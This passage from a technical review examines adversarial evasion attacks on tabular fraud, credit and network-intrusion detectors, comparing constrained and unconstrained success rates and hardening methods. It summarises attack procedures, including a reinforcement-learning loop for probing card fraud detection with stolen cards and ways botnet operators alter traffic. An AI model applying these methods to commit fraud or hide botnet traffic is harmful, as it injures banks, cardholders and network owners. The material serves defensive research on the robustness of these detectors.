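Between 60% and 100% of attacks evaded detection, depending on the detector. That range covers all the detectors in the study, so it isn't an estimate for tree ensembles. Extra knowledge made little difference unless the attacker knew everything. One likely reason is that even the black-box attacker has a month of the victim's transfers, as well as an old dataset or one from another bank to train the oracle.

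Another limitation is that the fraud was artificial. The supervised detectors learned patterns that the researchers had designed, and real fraud may be more varied. A detector trained on real cases might catch more or fewer of these attacks.

### Attackers who see only the stolen card

Infecting a victim's phone is harder than buying a card number. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, argue that this limits how often fraudsters can use attacks like those on the Italian bank data. Some detectors also use the history of the shop's payment terminal, which malware on a customer's phone doesn't reveal. Lunghi and colleagues therefore divide a payment into three groups of features:

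x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The attacker chooses the features x_c, such as the amount. They know the features x_k, such as the card number, but can't change them. They neither know nor directly choose the features x_u, such as totals from earlier payments. They understand in general how the detector works but not its trained parameters.

Suppose a tree tests whether a card's daily total is above $1,000. A fraudster paying $200 doesn't know whether the cardholder has already spent $100 or $900 that day, so the payment could leave the total on either side of the threshold. The fraudster needs a type of payment that evades detection on most cards, whatever their history.

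Every query is also a real payment that can get the card blocked. FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to make the best use of a limited number of attempts:

1. The program sees the known features of a stolen card.
2. It calculates an average and a spread for each feature that it controls, then draws the payment's values at random from that distribution.
3. It submits the payment. The detector combines fixed rules with a trained classifier, and both must accept the payment.
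4. The program receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if not.
5. It adjusts the averages and spreads to make rewarded choices more likely, then moves on to the next card.

The difficulty is deciding how many cards to use for learning. In an invented example, a fraudster has a pattern that works 40% of the time. Testing alternatives on 20 cards, with a 20% success rate, could reveal one that works 80% of the time. With 100 cards in total, testing leads to an expected 68 successful payments instead of 40. With only 25, it leads to 8 instead of 10, so the fraudster would do better to keep the old pattern.

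This attack has no original record to alter, so the usual success rates don't apply. The natural measure is the number of payments that succeed out of a given number of attempts. That number depends on when the counting starts, because a program that fails often at first may succeed more often later.

Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA against two fraud detectors on three datasets, which included real and synthetic data. They conclude that it works despite the attacker's limited knowledge, and call it the most effective attack on card fraud detection. They also rate several families of attack against six requirements, such as working without training data or the victim's history. Only FRAUD-RLA meets all six, but the researchers chose the requirements to match their own threat model.

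The reward is also the same for a $1 payment as for a $1,000 one, so the program could learn to make tiny payments that no fraudster would bother with. Multiplying the reward by the payment amount and subtracting the cost of a blocked card would bring it closer to the profits that Kireev and colleagues measured.

Evasion is also harder when the detector changes over time. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that researchers have developed most attacks against fixed models, while many real systems process a constant stream of new data. A bank that retrains its detector may block a pattern that the fraudster used dozens of cards to find. Lunghi and colleagues expect such updates to be too slow to stop a fast attack, but retraining would still force the fraudster to start learning again.

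## How have intrusion detectors fared under realistic attacks?

A network intrusion detector looks for hostile traffic, such as a hijacked computer contacting the attacker who controls it or a flood of requests meant to bring down a website. Many detectors classify each connection from a summary instead of the traffic itself, and random forests are a well-established choice for this task. Most columns in the summary come from counting and timing the same packets, so an attacker can rarely change one column without changing others.

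### What is in a flow record?

Computers send data in small units called packets. A flow is the series of packets that two programs exchange over one connection, and a flow record summarizes it in one row. The row lists the protocol (such as TCP or UDP), the port, the packet and byte counts, and the duration. It often includes TCP flags, markers that open, close or reset a connection. Software then calculates rates and averages from the counts.

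| Relation | Reason |
|---|---|
| packets per second = packets ÷ duration | Software calculates the rate from the other two. |
| mean packet size = bytes ÷ packets | Software calculates the mean from the other two. |
| duration = (packets − 1) × mean gap | Ten packets have nine gaps between them. |
| bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets | Most networks limit a packet to about 1,500 bytes. |
| TCP flags appear only with TCP | Other protocols don't have these flags. |

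### What can a botnet operator change?

An attacker who controls hijacked machines can make them pad packets with useless bytes, send extra packets or wait longer between packets. In an invented example, one of these machines sends 10 packets over 20 seconds.

| Change | Packets | Bytes | Duration | Bytes per packet | Packets per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 20 s | 100 | 0.5 |
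| Add 50 bytes to each packet | 10 | 1,500 | 20 s | 150 | 0.5 |
| Send 10 more packets of 100 bytes | 20 | 2,000 | 20 s | 100 | 1.0 |
| Double the gaps | 10 | 1,000 | 40 s | 100 | 0.25 |
| Edit only the duration in the record | 10 | 1,000 | 40 s | 100 | 0.5 |

No traffic could produce the last row, because 10 packets in 40 seconds is 0.25 a second.

The operator can't remove packets that carry stolen data or instructions. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the machine's task. A machine that contacts its operator once an hour can easily wait another minute, but a flood of requests is less effective if it slows down. If the operator pads packets, they can program their own server to ignore the extra bytes, but a victim's server might reject them.

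### Random forests that detect botnets

Apruzzese and Colajanni (2018), in *Evading botnet detectors based on flows and random forest with adversarial samples*, tested a random forest that separates botnet flows from benign ones. Using a public dataset of real, labelled flows, they found that attackers could easily evade it with slight, targeted changes to their machines' activity.

Detectors built for encrypted traffic can also be evaded. Geiginger and Zseby (2024), in *Evading Botnet Detection*, trained a random forest and a support vector machine using only features that remain visible under encryption. Both models performed well until the researchers manipulated selected features of the attack flows. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size or timing, which attackers can change with padding and delays.

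As with fraud models, an outsider would probably get little feedback on these changes. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) argue in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* that an attacker who got through a company's layers of defence and could modify the detector wouldn't need an evasion attack.

### How many altered flows are impossible?

*A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) includes a 2022 experiment that checked altered flows for impossible values. All seven attacks used the gradients of the detector, a neural network, so the numerical results don't carry over to tree ensembles. The table covers three of the attacks on two datasets. Before the attacks, the network detected 88.01% of malicious flows in UNSW-NB15 and 99.52% in CIDDS-001.

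| Dataset | Attack | Still detected | Value out of range | Yes/no field not 0 or 1 | Several categories at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 11.99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | C&W L0 | 11.03% | 32.77% | 15.19% | 0.02% |
| UNSW-NB15 | JSMA | 11.99% | 6.52% | 68.32% | 68.32% |
| CIDDS-001 | FGSM | 0.47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIDDS-001 | C&W L0 | 9.03% | 0.43% | 99.74% | 0.48% |
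| CIDDS-001 | JSMA | 0.47% | 0% | 0.67% | 0.67% |

FGSM shifts every column by a small amount, so all its records broke all three rules. C&W L0 and JSMA changed only one or two columns on average in these datasets, so they broke fewer rules. The impossible values included a connection lasting −22 seconds, a transfer of −200 megabytes, and a "time to live" of 474, though the packet field for it can't go above 255.

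Merzouk ran the attacks without the usual step of clipping values to their allowed range, which would have easily prevented some of these errors. Merzouk also took each column's range from the test data, so a few values outside it might be unusual but possible.

FGSM, JSMA and a third attack, BIM, all left the same share of flows detected, and Merzouk found no clear explanation. The most likely explanation is that the attacks reversed every decision. On UNSW-NB15, the network missed 11.99% of malicious flows before the attacks and detected 11.99% after them. The figures for the other two datasets match to within 0.01 of a percentage point. If this explanation is right, every flow that the network had detected evaded it after the attacks, and the network detected the flows it had previously missed, which a real attacker would have left unmodified.

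On CIDDS-001, at least 98.6% of JSMA's records passed all three checks. Some of these records may still be invalid, because the checks don't cover relations between columns, which Merzouk discusses as a fourth requirement. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 80.3% of altered records were invalid for traffic from connected devices. That figure is a maximum, and the share varies widely between attacks, so it is a poor guide to how any particular tree ensemble would fare.

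### Learning the rules from past attacks

An attack can avoid many of these errors by copying values and combinations from real flows. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) presents a method that does this without gradients, so it works on tree ensembles. The attacker needs to know which features the detector uses and how it classifies each flow.

1. The tester lists the numerical columns, the categorical columns and any categories that must stay fixed.
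2. For each type of attack in the data, the program records the lowest and highest value of every numerical column. It also records which categories occur together.
3. It changes each numerical column with a set probability, which was 60% in the tests. The size of the change is (maximum − minimum) × ε, where ε is a random number from 0.1 to 0.3. The direction is random unless the value is already at one end of the range, and the result must stay within the range.
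4. With a probability of 40%, it replaces the flow's categories with another recorded combination that has the same fixed values.
5. It submits the altered flow to the detector. Flows that the detector still catches go through another round, up to a maximum of 50.

Suppose one type of attack has flows lasting from 0 to 100 seconds. A 30-second flow would change by 10 to 30 seconds, so its new duration would be either 0 to 20 seconds or 40 to 60. A single very long flow would widen the range and make every change larger.

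Vitorino and colleagues tested neural networks and forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 32. One forest and one neural network used flows from an office network, and the other pair used flows from connected devices. The attack tried to make malicious flows look benign. Accuracy is the share of malicious flows that a model classified correctly.

| | Office network (CIC-IDS2017) | Connected devices (IoT-23) |
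|---|---|---|
| Numerical columns | 58 | 8 |
| Categorical columns, after one-hot encoding | 25 | 34 |
| Fixed categories | port, protocol | port, protocol, service |
| Random forest | down by about 33% after one round, very low after 50 | levelled off at about 86% |
| Neural network | down by about 15% after one round, very low after 50 | below 50% from round 43 |

The researchers suggest, based on the results for connected devices, that tree models may be more robust than neural networks on this kind of traffic. But on the office network, the forest's performance dropped faster. The attack could change 58 numerical columns in one case and only 8 in the other, which may explain much of the difference between the two forests.

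The method keeps categories consistent with each other, but in these tests it changed the numerical columns independently. To judge realism, Vitorino and colleagues examined one randomly chosen flow from each network. The office flow came from Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. Vitorino and colleagues describe the altered flow as valid traffic, but its figures are inconsistent with that description.

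| | Original flow | Altered flow |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.0 s | 119.0 s |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
| Number of packets implied by the rate | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.6 s | 19.4 s |
| Number of packets implied by the gap | 9.0 | 7.1 |

Both calculations give nine packets for the original flow, but they give two different fractional numbers for the altered one, so no connection could produce the altered record.

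The problem probably affects most of the altered office flows. If each numerical column has a 60% chance of changing, the chance that duration, packet rate and mean gap all stay the same in a given round is 0.4³, or 6.4%. In the other 94% of rounds, at least one changes, and independent changes will almost never keep the three consistent. The low accuracy on the office network is therefore weak evidence that real traffic could evade the forest. A consistent version of the Slowloris flow, with seven packets over 119 seconds, might still evade it, but the test didn't include one.

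Two older attacks, JSMA and OnePixel, did worse on the same Slowloris flow. JSMA gave the flow two destination ports at once and added the flag that ends a connection. OnePixel added the flag that resets a connection. Either flag would make Slowloris fail, because it needs connections to stay open.

*An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) later reused the adaptive method for both test records and extra training records. The benchmark's results would have the same weakness if its settings also let linked numerical columns change separately.

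### A boosted-tree detector with four features

Silva and colleagues, two of whom helped invent the adaptive method, included it in AURORA, their tool for testing tabular models. They attacked a detector built with CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and trained on GeNIS, a network-intrusion dataset. The detector uses only four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets sent, the protocol and the state of the connection. Its accuracy before any attack was 99.74%.

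The researchers tried to make 737 malicious flows from a sample of 1,000 look benign. They ran three general-purpose attacks, each in two versions. One version ignored the domain constraints. The other, which they call "constrained", repaired each record after the attack by rounding the byte count to a whole number and keeping only the largest value in each one-hot block.

| Attack | Success, rules ignored | Success, repaired afterwards |
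|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | 12.21% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 48.3% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive patterns | – | 84.53% |

The first column gives gross success rates. The repaired rates of Boundary and HopSkipJump aren't constrained success rates in the sense used here, because neither attack applied the rules during its search. ZOO probably failed because the boosted trees' score was flat around each flow, though its default settings may also have contributed, as in the credit tests by Cartella and colleagues.

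Without repair, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in the columns for connection state, which should contain only 0 or 1. The average value in each of these columns was above 700. A tree that tests whether a column is above 0.5 treats 700 just like 1, so the detector processed these connections as if they were in many states at once, a combination absent from its training data. One possible cause is that the attack software drew its starting values for all columns from a single range, which the byte counts had made very wide.

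If so, the largest value in each block was more or less random, and so was the category that the repair kept. HopSkipJump's 48.3% may then mostly reflect how often the detector accepts a malicious flow with an arbitrary protocol and state. The distances support this. AURORA counts each category swap as 2, and the median distance for repaired HopSkipJump records was 4.0, which corresponds to swapping both categories and hardly changing the numeric features.

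A botnet operator could change the connection state, for example by resetting a connection instead of closing it normally. Changing the protocol is harder, because the program at the other end has to use it too. The repair also doesn't check whether protocol and state fit together, so it would accept a UDP flow that ended with a TCP reset. The adaptive method draws its combinations from real flows, which makes its 84.53% more credible, but Silva and colleagues don't mention keeping the protocol fixed, which the 2022 tests did.

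The tool's plausibility threshold is too loose to do much to correct this. For this detector it was about 4.03, just enough to allow swaps of both categories, and the medians of the numerical features contributed only 0.03 of that. AURORA also penalizes invalid categories only when a record is already beyond the threshold. A flow that is half "reset" and half "closed" would differ from the original in two columns, for a distance of about 2, so it would not be penalized.

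A feature's median is a questionable guide to how far an attacker could plausibly change it, because the median only measures the feature's typical value. For example, if most flows send few bytes, the median is close to zero, but it may be easy to pad a flow with thousands of bytes.

AURORA combines its measurements into a robustness score from 0 to 100. Under the most effective attacks, the detector scored 13 when the tests used repaired records and the adaptive method, but 73 when they used the versions that ignored the rules. The second score is higher because AURORA gives almost no weight to attacks that succeed with wildly invalid records. Silva and colleagues warn that such a score reflects unsuitable attacks rather than a robust model.

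The detector may also be easier to evade than one in real use, because the researchers removed the feature that ranked as most important during feature selection. This feature counted connections that share a service and a source address, and they expected it to work poorly on unfamiliar machines. An operator would have to alter the pattern of many connections to change such a count, and that is harder than changing one flow.

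### Did anyone send the altered traffic?

Vitorino and colleagues, Silva and colleagues, and Merzouk all worked on rows of data, and none of them reports turning an altered record back into packets and sending them. Apruzzese and Colajanni describe changing the machines' activity, but they used an existing dataset of flow records, so they probably edited rows too. Cylab, whose *Adv-Bot* project on botnet attacks set out to examine the step from altered records back to packets, criticizes most research in the field for omitting it.

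Even a record that obeys every relation in the first table can be hard to produce. Software that builds flow records usually closes a flow after a period of silence. If that limit is 15 seconds and the operator adds a 30-second pause, the detector receives two short flows instead of one long one. Padding a packet beyond 1,500 bytes forces it to be split, which raises the packet count, and the other machine may send extra acknowledgements. These side effects can undo an evasion or cause one that the tester didn't plan.

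A tester can catch such effects by changing the packets in a recording of real botnet traffic and running the detector's own software on the result. Every column then comes from actual packets, so the totals and averages agree. But the recording will still contain the original reply even if the malware would mishandle a padded instruction or a server would time out after a long pause. To find out whether the attack still works, the tester has to run the modified malware on an isolated network and check that its instructions arrive.

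## How far is constrained attack success from unconstrained estimates?

Domain constraints rule out some evasions, so enforcing them should lower an attack's success rate. But in published results, the constrained rate is often higher than the unconstrained one because the two rates come from different attacks. The gap depends as much on the attack and the perturbation budget as on the constraints.

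### What each rate can prove

For a given model, set of starting records and budget, let U be the share of records that have any evasion within the budget, and V the share that have a valid one. Every valid evasion is also an evasion, so V ≤ U. An exact solver that finishes on every record finds both shares. Search attacks miss some evasions, so their success rates only give lower bounds on U and V.

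| Measured rate | U (any evasion) | V (valid evasion) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross rate of a search attack | at least this high | no bound |
| Post-filter rate of a search attack | at least this high | at least this high |
| Constrained rate of a search attack | at least this high | at least this high |
| Gross rate of a complete solver | exactly this | at most this high |
| Constrained rate of a complete solver | at least this high | exactly this |

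Suppose 600 of 1,000 starting records have an evasion and 450 have a valid one. A weak attack that ignores the constraints changes 100 decisions, all with invalid records, while a good constrained search finds valid evasions for 400. The gross rate is 10%, the post-filter rate 0% and the constrained rate 40%. The constraints rule out every evasion for 150 of the 600 records, but they appear to quadruple the attacker's success when the constrained rate is compared with the gross rate.

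Filtering reduced the tree-path attack's success rate on the bank's overdraft forest from 74.86% to 0%, so the bank learned only that V was at least 0%, which is true of every model.

Domain constraints alone also don't lower attack success. An attacker who can change every feature by any amount can copy a genuine record that the model already accepts and that obeys every rule, so U and V are both 100%. Simonetto and colleagues make a similar point about large budgets. Constraints matter only when a budget or immutable features prevent this copying.

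### Four random forests

Simonetto and colleagues attacked random forests on four datasets with the tree-path attack, which ignores the constraints, and with MoEvA2, their genetic search, which accounts for them. They also report how often MoEvA2 changed the decision, whether or not the resulting example was valid.

| Dataset | Tree-path, gross | Tree-path, post-filter | MoEvA2, validity ignored | MoEvA2, constrained |
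|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 11.86% | 0% | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| CTU-13 (botnets) | 13.02% | 0% | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Malware | 51.99% | 0% | 100% | 39.30% |
| Phishing addresses | 11.25% | 8.50% | 32.06% | 31.89% |

The post-filter rate was lower than the constrained rate on all four datasets. The tree-path attack's gross rate was lower than the constrained rate for loans and phishing addresses but higher for botnets and malware. A tester who used the gross rate to estimate the constrained rate wouldn't know whether the estimate was too high or too low.

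The two MoEvA2 columns give a better idea of how much the constraints reduce attack success, because one search produced both. Of the 1,129 phishing addresses, the search changed the decision for 362 and found a valid evasion for 360. For malware, the constraints removed 61% of the successes. The number of relational constraints doesn't explain the difference, since malware has 7 and phishing has 14.

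The distance budget may explain some of the gap. Simonetto and colleagues allowed an L2 distance of 4.0 for CTU-13 and 0.2 for the other datasets. They scaled features from 0 to 1, so switching a yes/no feature is a change of 1, which exceeds the 0.2 budget. Their definition of a valid record includes the budget, but their definition of a changed decision doesn't mention it, so the gross rates may include larger changes. If they do, some of the drop from 100% to 39.30% on malware comes from the budget rather than the rules.

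On the botnet data, the constrained success rate of 5.41% amounts to just over 20 records. Even with validity ignored, MoEvA2 changed fewer decisions than the tree-path attack. Unless the tree-path attack's extra evasions exceeded the budget, MoEvA2 missed evasions that this simpler attack found, and it may have missed valid ones too.

### The same search on other models

With the same rules and budgets, MoEvA2's constrained success rates were much higher against neural networks than against forests, at 97.48% on LCLD and 100% on CTU-13. Either the forests really are harder to evade, or MoEvA2 is worse at finding adversarial examples for them.

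The ordinary gradient attack described earlier found no valid evasions against these two networks. C-PGD, which adds penalties for broken constraints to the attack's objective, raised the success rate to only 9.85% on LCLD and left it at 0% on CTU-13. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the CTU-13 result to the dataset's 360 constraints, whose penalties can push the search in opposing directions.

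Neural networks also differ greatly in robustness, so a result from one is a poor guide even to others. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues tested five kinds of neural network on CTU-13 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Under their strongest attack, TabNet detected none of the botnet traffic, while TabTransformer and STG detected 95.3%, the same as before the attack.

The choice of attack also mattered a lot. The same study introduced CAPGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its step size and repairs records as it runs. On loans, the VIME network correctly classified 2.6% of records under CAPGD and 24.1% under MoEvA2. On botnets, VIME correctly classified 95.1% under CAPGD and 40.8% under MoEvA2. The same rules applied to both attacks, and an invalid record counted as a failed attack.

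For boosted trees, the best constrained figures come from Djilani and colleagues, who report the share of records that a model still classifies correctly. Dividing the drop by the share before the attack turns their results into constrained success rates for MoEvA2:

| Data | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 57% | 85% |
| Phishing addresses | 50% | 83% |
| Intensive-care patients | 78% | 56% |

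Attack success rates against forests on the loan and phishing address data are higher than in the earlier study, but the L2 budget was larger, at 0.5, and the loan data had 28 features instead of 47.

The 57% for the loan forest may be far below V, because the records created to fool VIME evaded this forest more often than the direct attack did. If those records satisfy the rules and stay within the budget, the direct attack underestimated V by at least 32 percentage points. That gap is larger than the one caused by constraints in three of the four MoEvA2 comparisons above.

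### FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to compare ways of handling constraints while keeping the data, model, attack and budget the same. They took a 10% sample of each dataset, used 60% of it for training and 20% for testing, and repeated the tests with three random seeds. Their main attack, CAPGD with ten steps, needs gradients, so these results come from a neural network with two hidden layers. The attack could change each column by up to 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical columns.

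They handled the constraints in four ways:

- The unconstrained attack ignores them.
- Filtering runs the same attack and then discards the invalid records.
- Projection repairs each record after every step. It recomputes the instalment on LCLD and restores the one-hot blocks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.
- Projection with a mask also freezes the features that the attacker can't change.

The published version of CAPGD already penalises broken rules and repairs records. Zeng and colleagues describe their unconstrained version as unmodified, so they presumably ran it without giving it a list of rules.

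The table shows how many altered records were valid and changed the decision, averaged over the three seeds.

| Dataset | Filtering | Projection | Projection with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The LCLD row is the clearest evidence against filtering. Filtering left fewer than four valid evasions, while an attack that repaired its records as it ran found thousands.

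The mask takes features away from the attacker, yet it raised the count of valid evasions on LCLD because it made the invalid records valid. It hardly affected how many decisions changed. With projection alone, 73.2% of the changed decisions came from valid records, so there were about 2,071.0 ÷ 0.732 = 2,829 changes in all. With the mask, there were 2,832.3, all from valid records.

This probably happened because the projection repairs only the instalment. Under another LCLD rule, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. Without a mask, the attack can break this rule by changing either number. Both come from the credit bureau, so a mask that freezes bureau records prevents this.

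On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect. Projection alone changed about 198 decisions, 93.7 of them with valid records. Adding the mask left only 4.3 changes, because the attack had relied mostly on columns that a fraudster can't control.

Zeng and colleagues don't report how many records they attacked, so these counts can't be converted into exact success rates. The LCLD test set should contain about 26,800 loans. If they attacked all of them, 2,832 is about 11%. Zeng and colleagues also count prediction changes in either direction, so the total may include good loans that the model newly predicts will default.

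### Why the filtered score is misleading

FraudBench's main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

Suppose a model ranks ten payments from most to least suspicious, and the two frauds come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75. If an attack moves the top fraud to ninth place, the other fraud rises to third, and the average falls to (1/3 + 2/9) ÷ 2, or 0.28.

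PR-AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking, about the share of fraud in the data for a random one, and about half that share for the worst possible one. This makes it more useful than accuracy for rare events, since a model that never flags anything is 96.5% accurate on IEEE-CIS.

| Dataset | Share of fraud or default | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Projection | Projection with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
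| LCLD | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the filtered score equals the score with no attack to three decimal places. Practically none of the altered records in these two datasets passed the filter, and PR-AUC can't be computed on an empty set, so the code probably restores the original record whenever the altered one fails. If it does, the filtered score mostly measures how well the model performs without an attack.

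The projection scores aren't fully constrained either, because they include invalid records. About 22% of the altered loans and 55% of the altered IEEE-CIS payments still broke a rule. Only the last column describes an attacker who obeys all the listed rules. Compared with that column, the unconstrained estimate is roughly accurate on LCLD but greatly exaggerates the damage on the two payment datasets.

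The LCLD score of 0.105 is about as low as PR-AUC can go with this share of defaults. The attack had to rank practically every default below every repaid loan, apparently by raising the scores of good borrowers as well as lowering those of bad ones. Real defaulters can't alter other people's applications, so 0.105 exaggerates what they could achieve.

FraudBench's results for XGBoost come mainly from Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. Zeng and colleagues ran it without constraints and with filtering, but not with projection or a mask.

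| Dataset | XGBoost, unconstrained | XGBoost, filtered | Neural network, unconstrained | Neural network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.179 | 0.360 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Sparkov | 0.109 | 0.678 | 0.003 | 0.625 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network looks more robust without constraints, and XGBoost looks more robust after filtering. As Zeng and colleagues conclude, the way a test handles constraints can change which model a company would choose, but neither result is a good basis for the choice. XGBoost's unconstrained score of 0.037 is close to that of a random ranking, and only 3.2% of the altered records behind it were valid. Its filtered score of 0.548 probably just shows that it ranks unaltered payments better than the network does. FraudBench therefore gives no constrained result for a tree model.

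Counting changed decisions can mislead too. On LCLD, Square Attack changed 2,797 of the network's decisions but only 290 of XGBoost's, although it also pushed XGBoost's ranking below random. The network was trained with extra weight on defaults, which tends to raise its scores. If XGBoost was trained without this weighting, few loans would have scored above a standard cut-off of 0.5 before the attack, leaving few decisions to change.

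### What a budget of 0.1 leaves out

Zeng and colleagues standardise the numerical columns but leave the one-hot columns as 0 or 1, so swapping a category requires ten times the budget. The projection undoes any smaller change to a one-hot block. The attack therefore could not make a valid category change on any of the datasets, even where the mask allowed it.

FraudBench's low count of 4.3 valid evasions on IEEE-CIS doesn't show that a fraudster with realistic control would fail, because its attacker couldn't change the card type, email domain or device. In tests by Kireev and colleagues on the same dataset, an attacker succeeded by changing only those three things.

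Changes in FraudBench can also exceed the budget, because it limits every change to 0.1 standard deviations and then recomputes the instalment without checking it again. For example, if loan amounts have a standard deviation of $9,000 and instalments one of $250, the attack can cut a $15,000 loan by $900. Over 36 months at 1% a month, this lowers the instalment by about $30, but the budget allows only $25.

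The instalment should still follow the amount, but the two attacks then have slightly different budgets. The constrained attack can reach records that the unconstrained attack can't, so V ≤ U is no longer guaranteed. A tester could fix this by leaving computed fields out of the budget in both attacks.

### How much depends on the attack and the budget?

The CCFD card data has no meaningful constraints to enforce, so differences between attack results on it must have other causes. XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The first score suggests a good detector, while the second is about what random ranking would give.

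The two attacks probably had different budgets. Square Attack could change each column by at most 0.1. HopSkipJump searches for the closest evasion it can find, however far away, and Zeng and colleagues don't mention a limit for it. In the intrusion tests by Silva and colleagues, the records HopSkipJump produced without constraints had a median distance of about 147, compared with a plausibility threshold of about 4.

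If fraudulent payments in CCFD are far from genuine ones, only large changes will hide them. The two attacks gave similar scores on LCLD (0.179 and 0.185) and IEEE-CIS (0.037 and 0.060), so small changes were apparently enough there. The CCFD test set also probably contains only about ten frauds, and the Square Attack score varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.223. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the budget, a tester could count only the HopSkipJump records that stay within 0.1.

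Comparing an attack with random noise shows how much of its success is due to the size of the budget. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did this for XGBoost on N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from connected devices. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attack evaded the model for 64.7% of records, and random noise of the same size did so for 26.1%. The gap was largest at a budget of 0.1, where it was 52 percentage points, so a test at 0.5 is less informative about the attack method itself. The experiment enforced no traffic rules, so these rates include any evasions that would break them.

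It can also be hard to tell which model is safer when success rates are close to 100%. The black-box attack in *Boundary on the Table* (2025) succeeded for 96.42% of records against XGBoost, 96.89% against a random forest and 95.68% against logistic regression on a forest cover dataset. Models this different are unlikely to be equally robust in every respect, and testing them at several smaller budgets would be more likely to show where they differ.

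### What a study should report

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting PR-AUC with and without the attack, the share of altered records that are valid, the number of valid records that change the decision, and the share of changed decisions that are valid. That is a good start, but their own results show that readers need more. A study should also report:

- the type of model and its cut-off
- the number of starting records, the model's original decisions on them and the decision the attacker wants
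- the full list of rules, the tolerance for equations and the share of genuine records that pass
- the mutable features, and whether the budget is large enough to switch a category
- the budget in ordinary units such as dollars or seconds, and whether it covers computed fields
- the settings of each attack, including the number of queries and repeated runs
- the success rate at several budgets, next to that of random changes of the same size

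The tester should calculate the gross, post-filter and constrained rates as shares of the same starting records. If the tester removes the invalid records before calculating a rate, an attack that produced very few usable evasions can seem successful.

Studies should also publish the result for each starting record, because different attacks succeed on different records. In the neural-network tests in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, CAPGD found valid evasions for 477 starting records that MoEvA2 and a graph search both missed, and MoEvA2 found them for 953 that the other two missed. A later study of the same model can then add its own valid evasions to the earlier ones and raise the lower bound on V.

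## Does hardening work better when the threat model is realistic?

Hardening a model means training it so that evasions become rarer or harder. Many methods prepare the model for small changes to any feature, within an L-p distance. Preparing it only for changes that attackers can make should reduce accuracy less, because the model can keep relying on features they can't change. To test this, researchers would train the same type of model with the same algorithm under each assumption, then run the same realistic attack on both versions. Studies of tree ensembles come close to this test, but the versions they compare usually differ in some other way too.

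### Leaving out the features the attacker controls

The simplest defence is a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues use it as a baseline. An attacker who stays within the threat model cannot change its predictions, so any other defence is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than this baseline.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without the attacker's features | Random guessing |
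|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS (card payments) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit (home loans) | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

These figures are probably for a neural network, but the defence works for any model. On the Twitter data it reduces performance by only 0.2 percentage points, so a more sophisticated defence could do very little better. On the home loans data the attacker can change most of the features, and the rest have little predictive value.

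This defence removes the features an attacker can change, so it needs a realistic threat model that specifies which ones those are. An L-p attacker can change every feature, so removing them all would leave the model with no features to use.

### Choosing splits with the attacker in mind

Ordinary tree training tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. Chen and colleagues judge each threshold by the worst result an attacker could cause within the limits set for that feature.

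In this invented example, a tree flags payments above some amount. The training data contain genuine payments of $100, $200 and $500 and fraudulent payments of $700, $800 and $1,000. The table shows the number of errors under three assumptions. In the last column, an L∞ budget lets every payment, genuine or fraudulent, move by up to $300 in either direction.

| Threshold | No attack | Fraudster can cut a payment by up to $300 | L∞ budget of $300 |
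|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $350 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $600 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| $750 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $900 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at $600, but the fraudster can then cut the $700 and $800 payments to below it. Training with the fraudster's real limits sets it at $350, which wrongly flags one genuine payment but catches all three frauds. Under the L∞ budget, every threshold misclassifies at least three of the six payments, which is no better than calling every payment genuine, so the tree would not split on the amount. A smaller L∞ budget of $50 would keep the threshold at $600, and the fraudster could still evade it in the same way.

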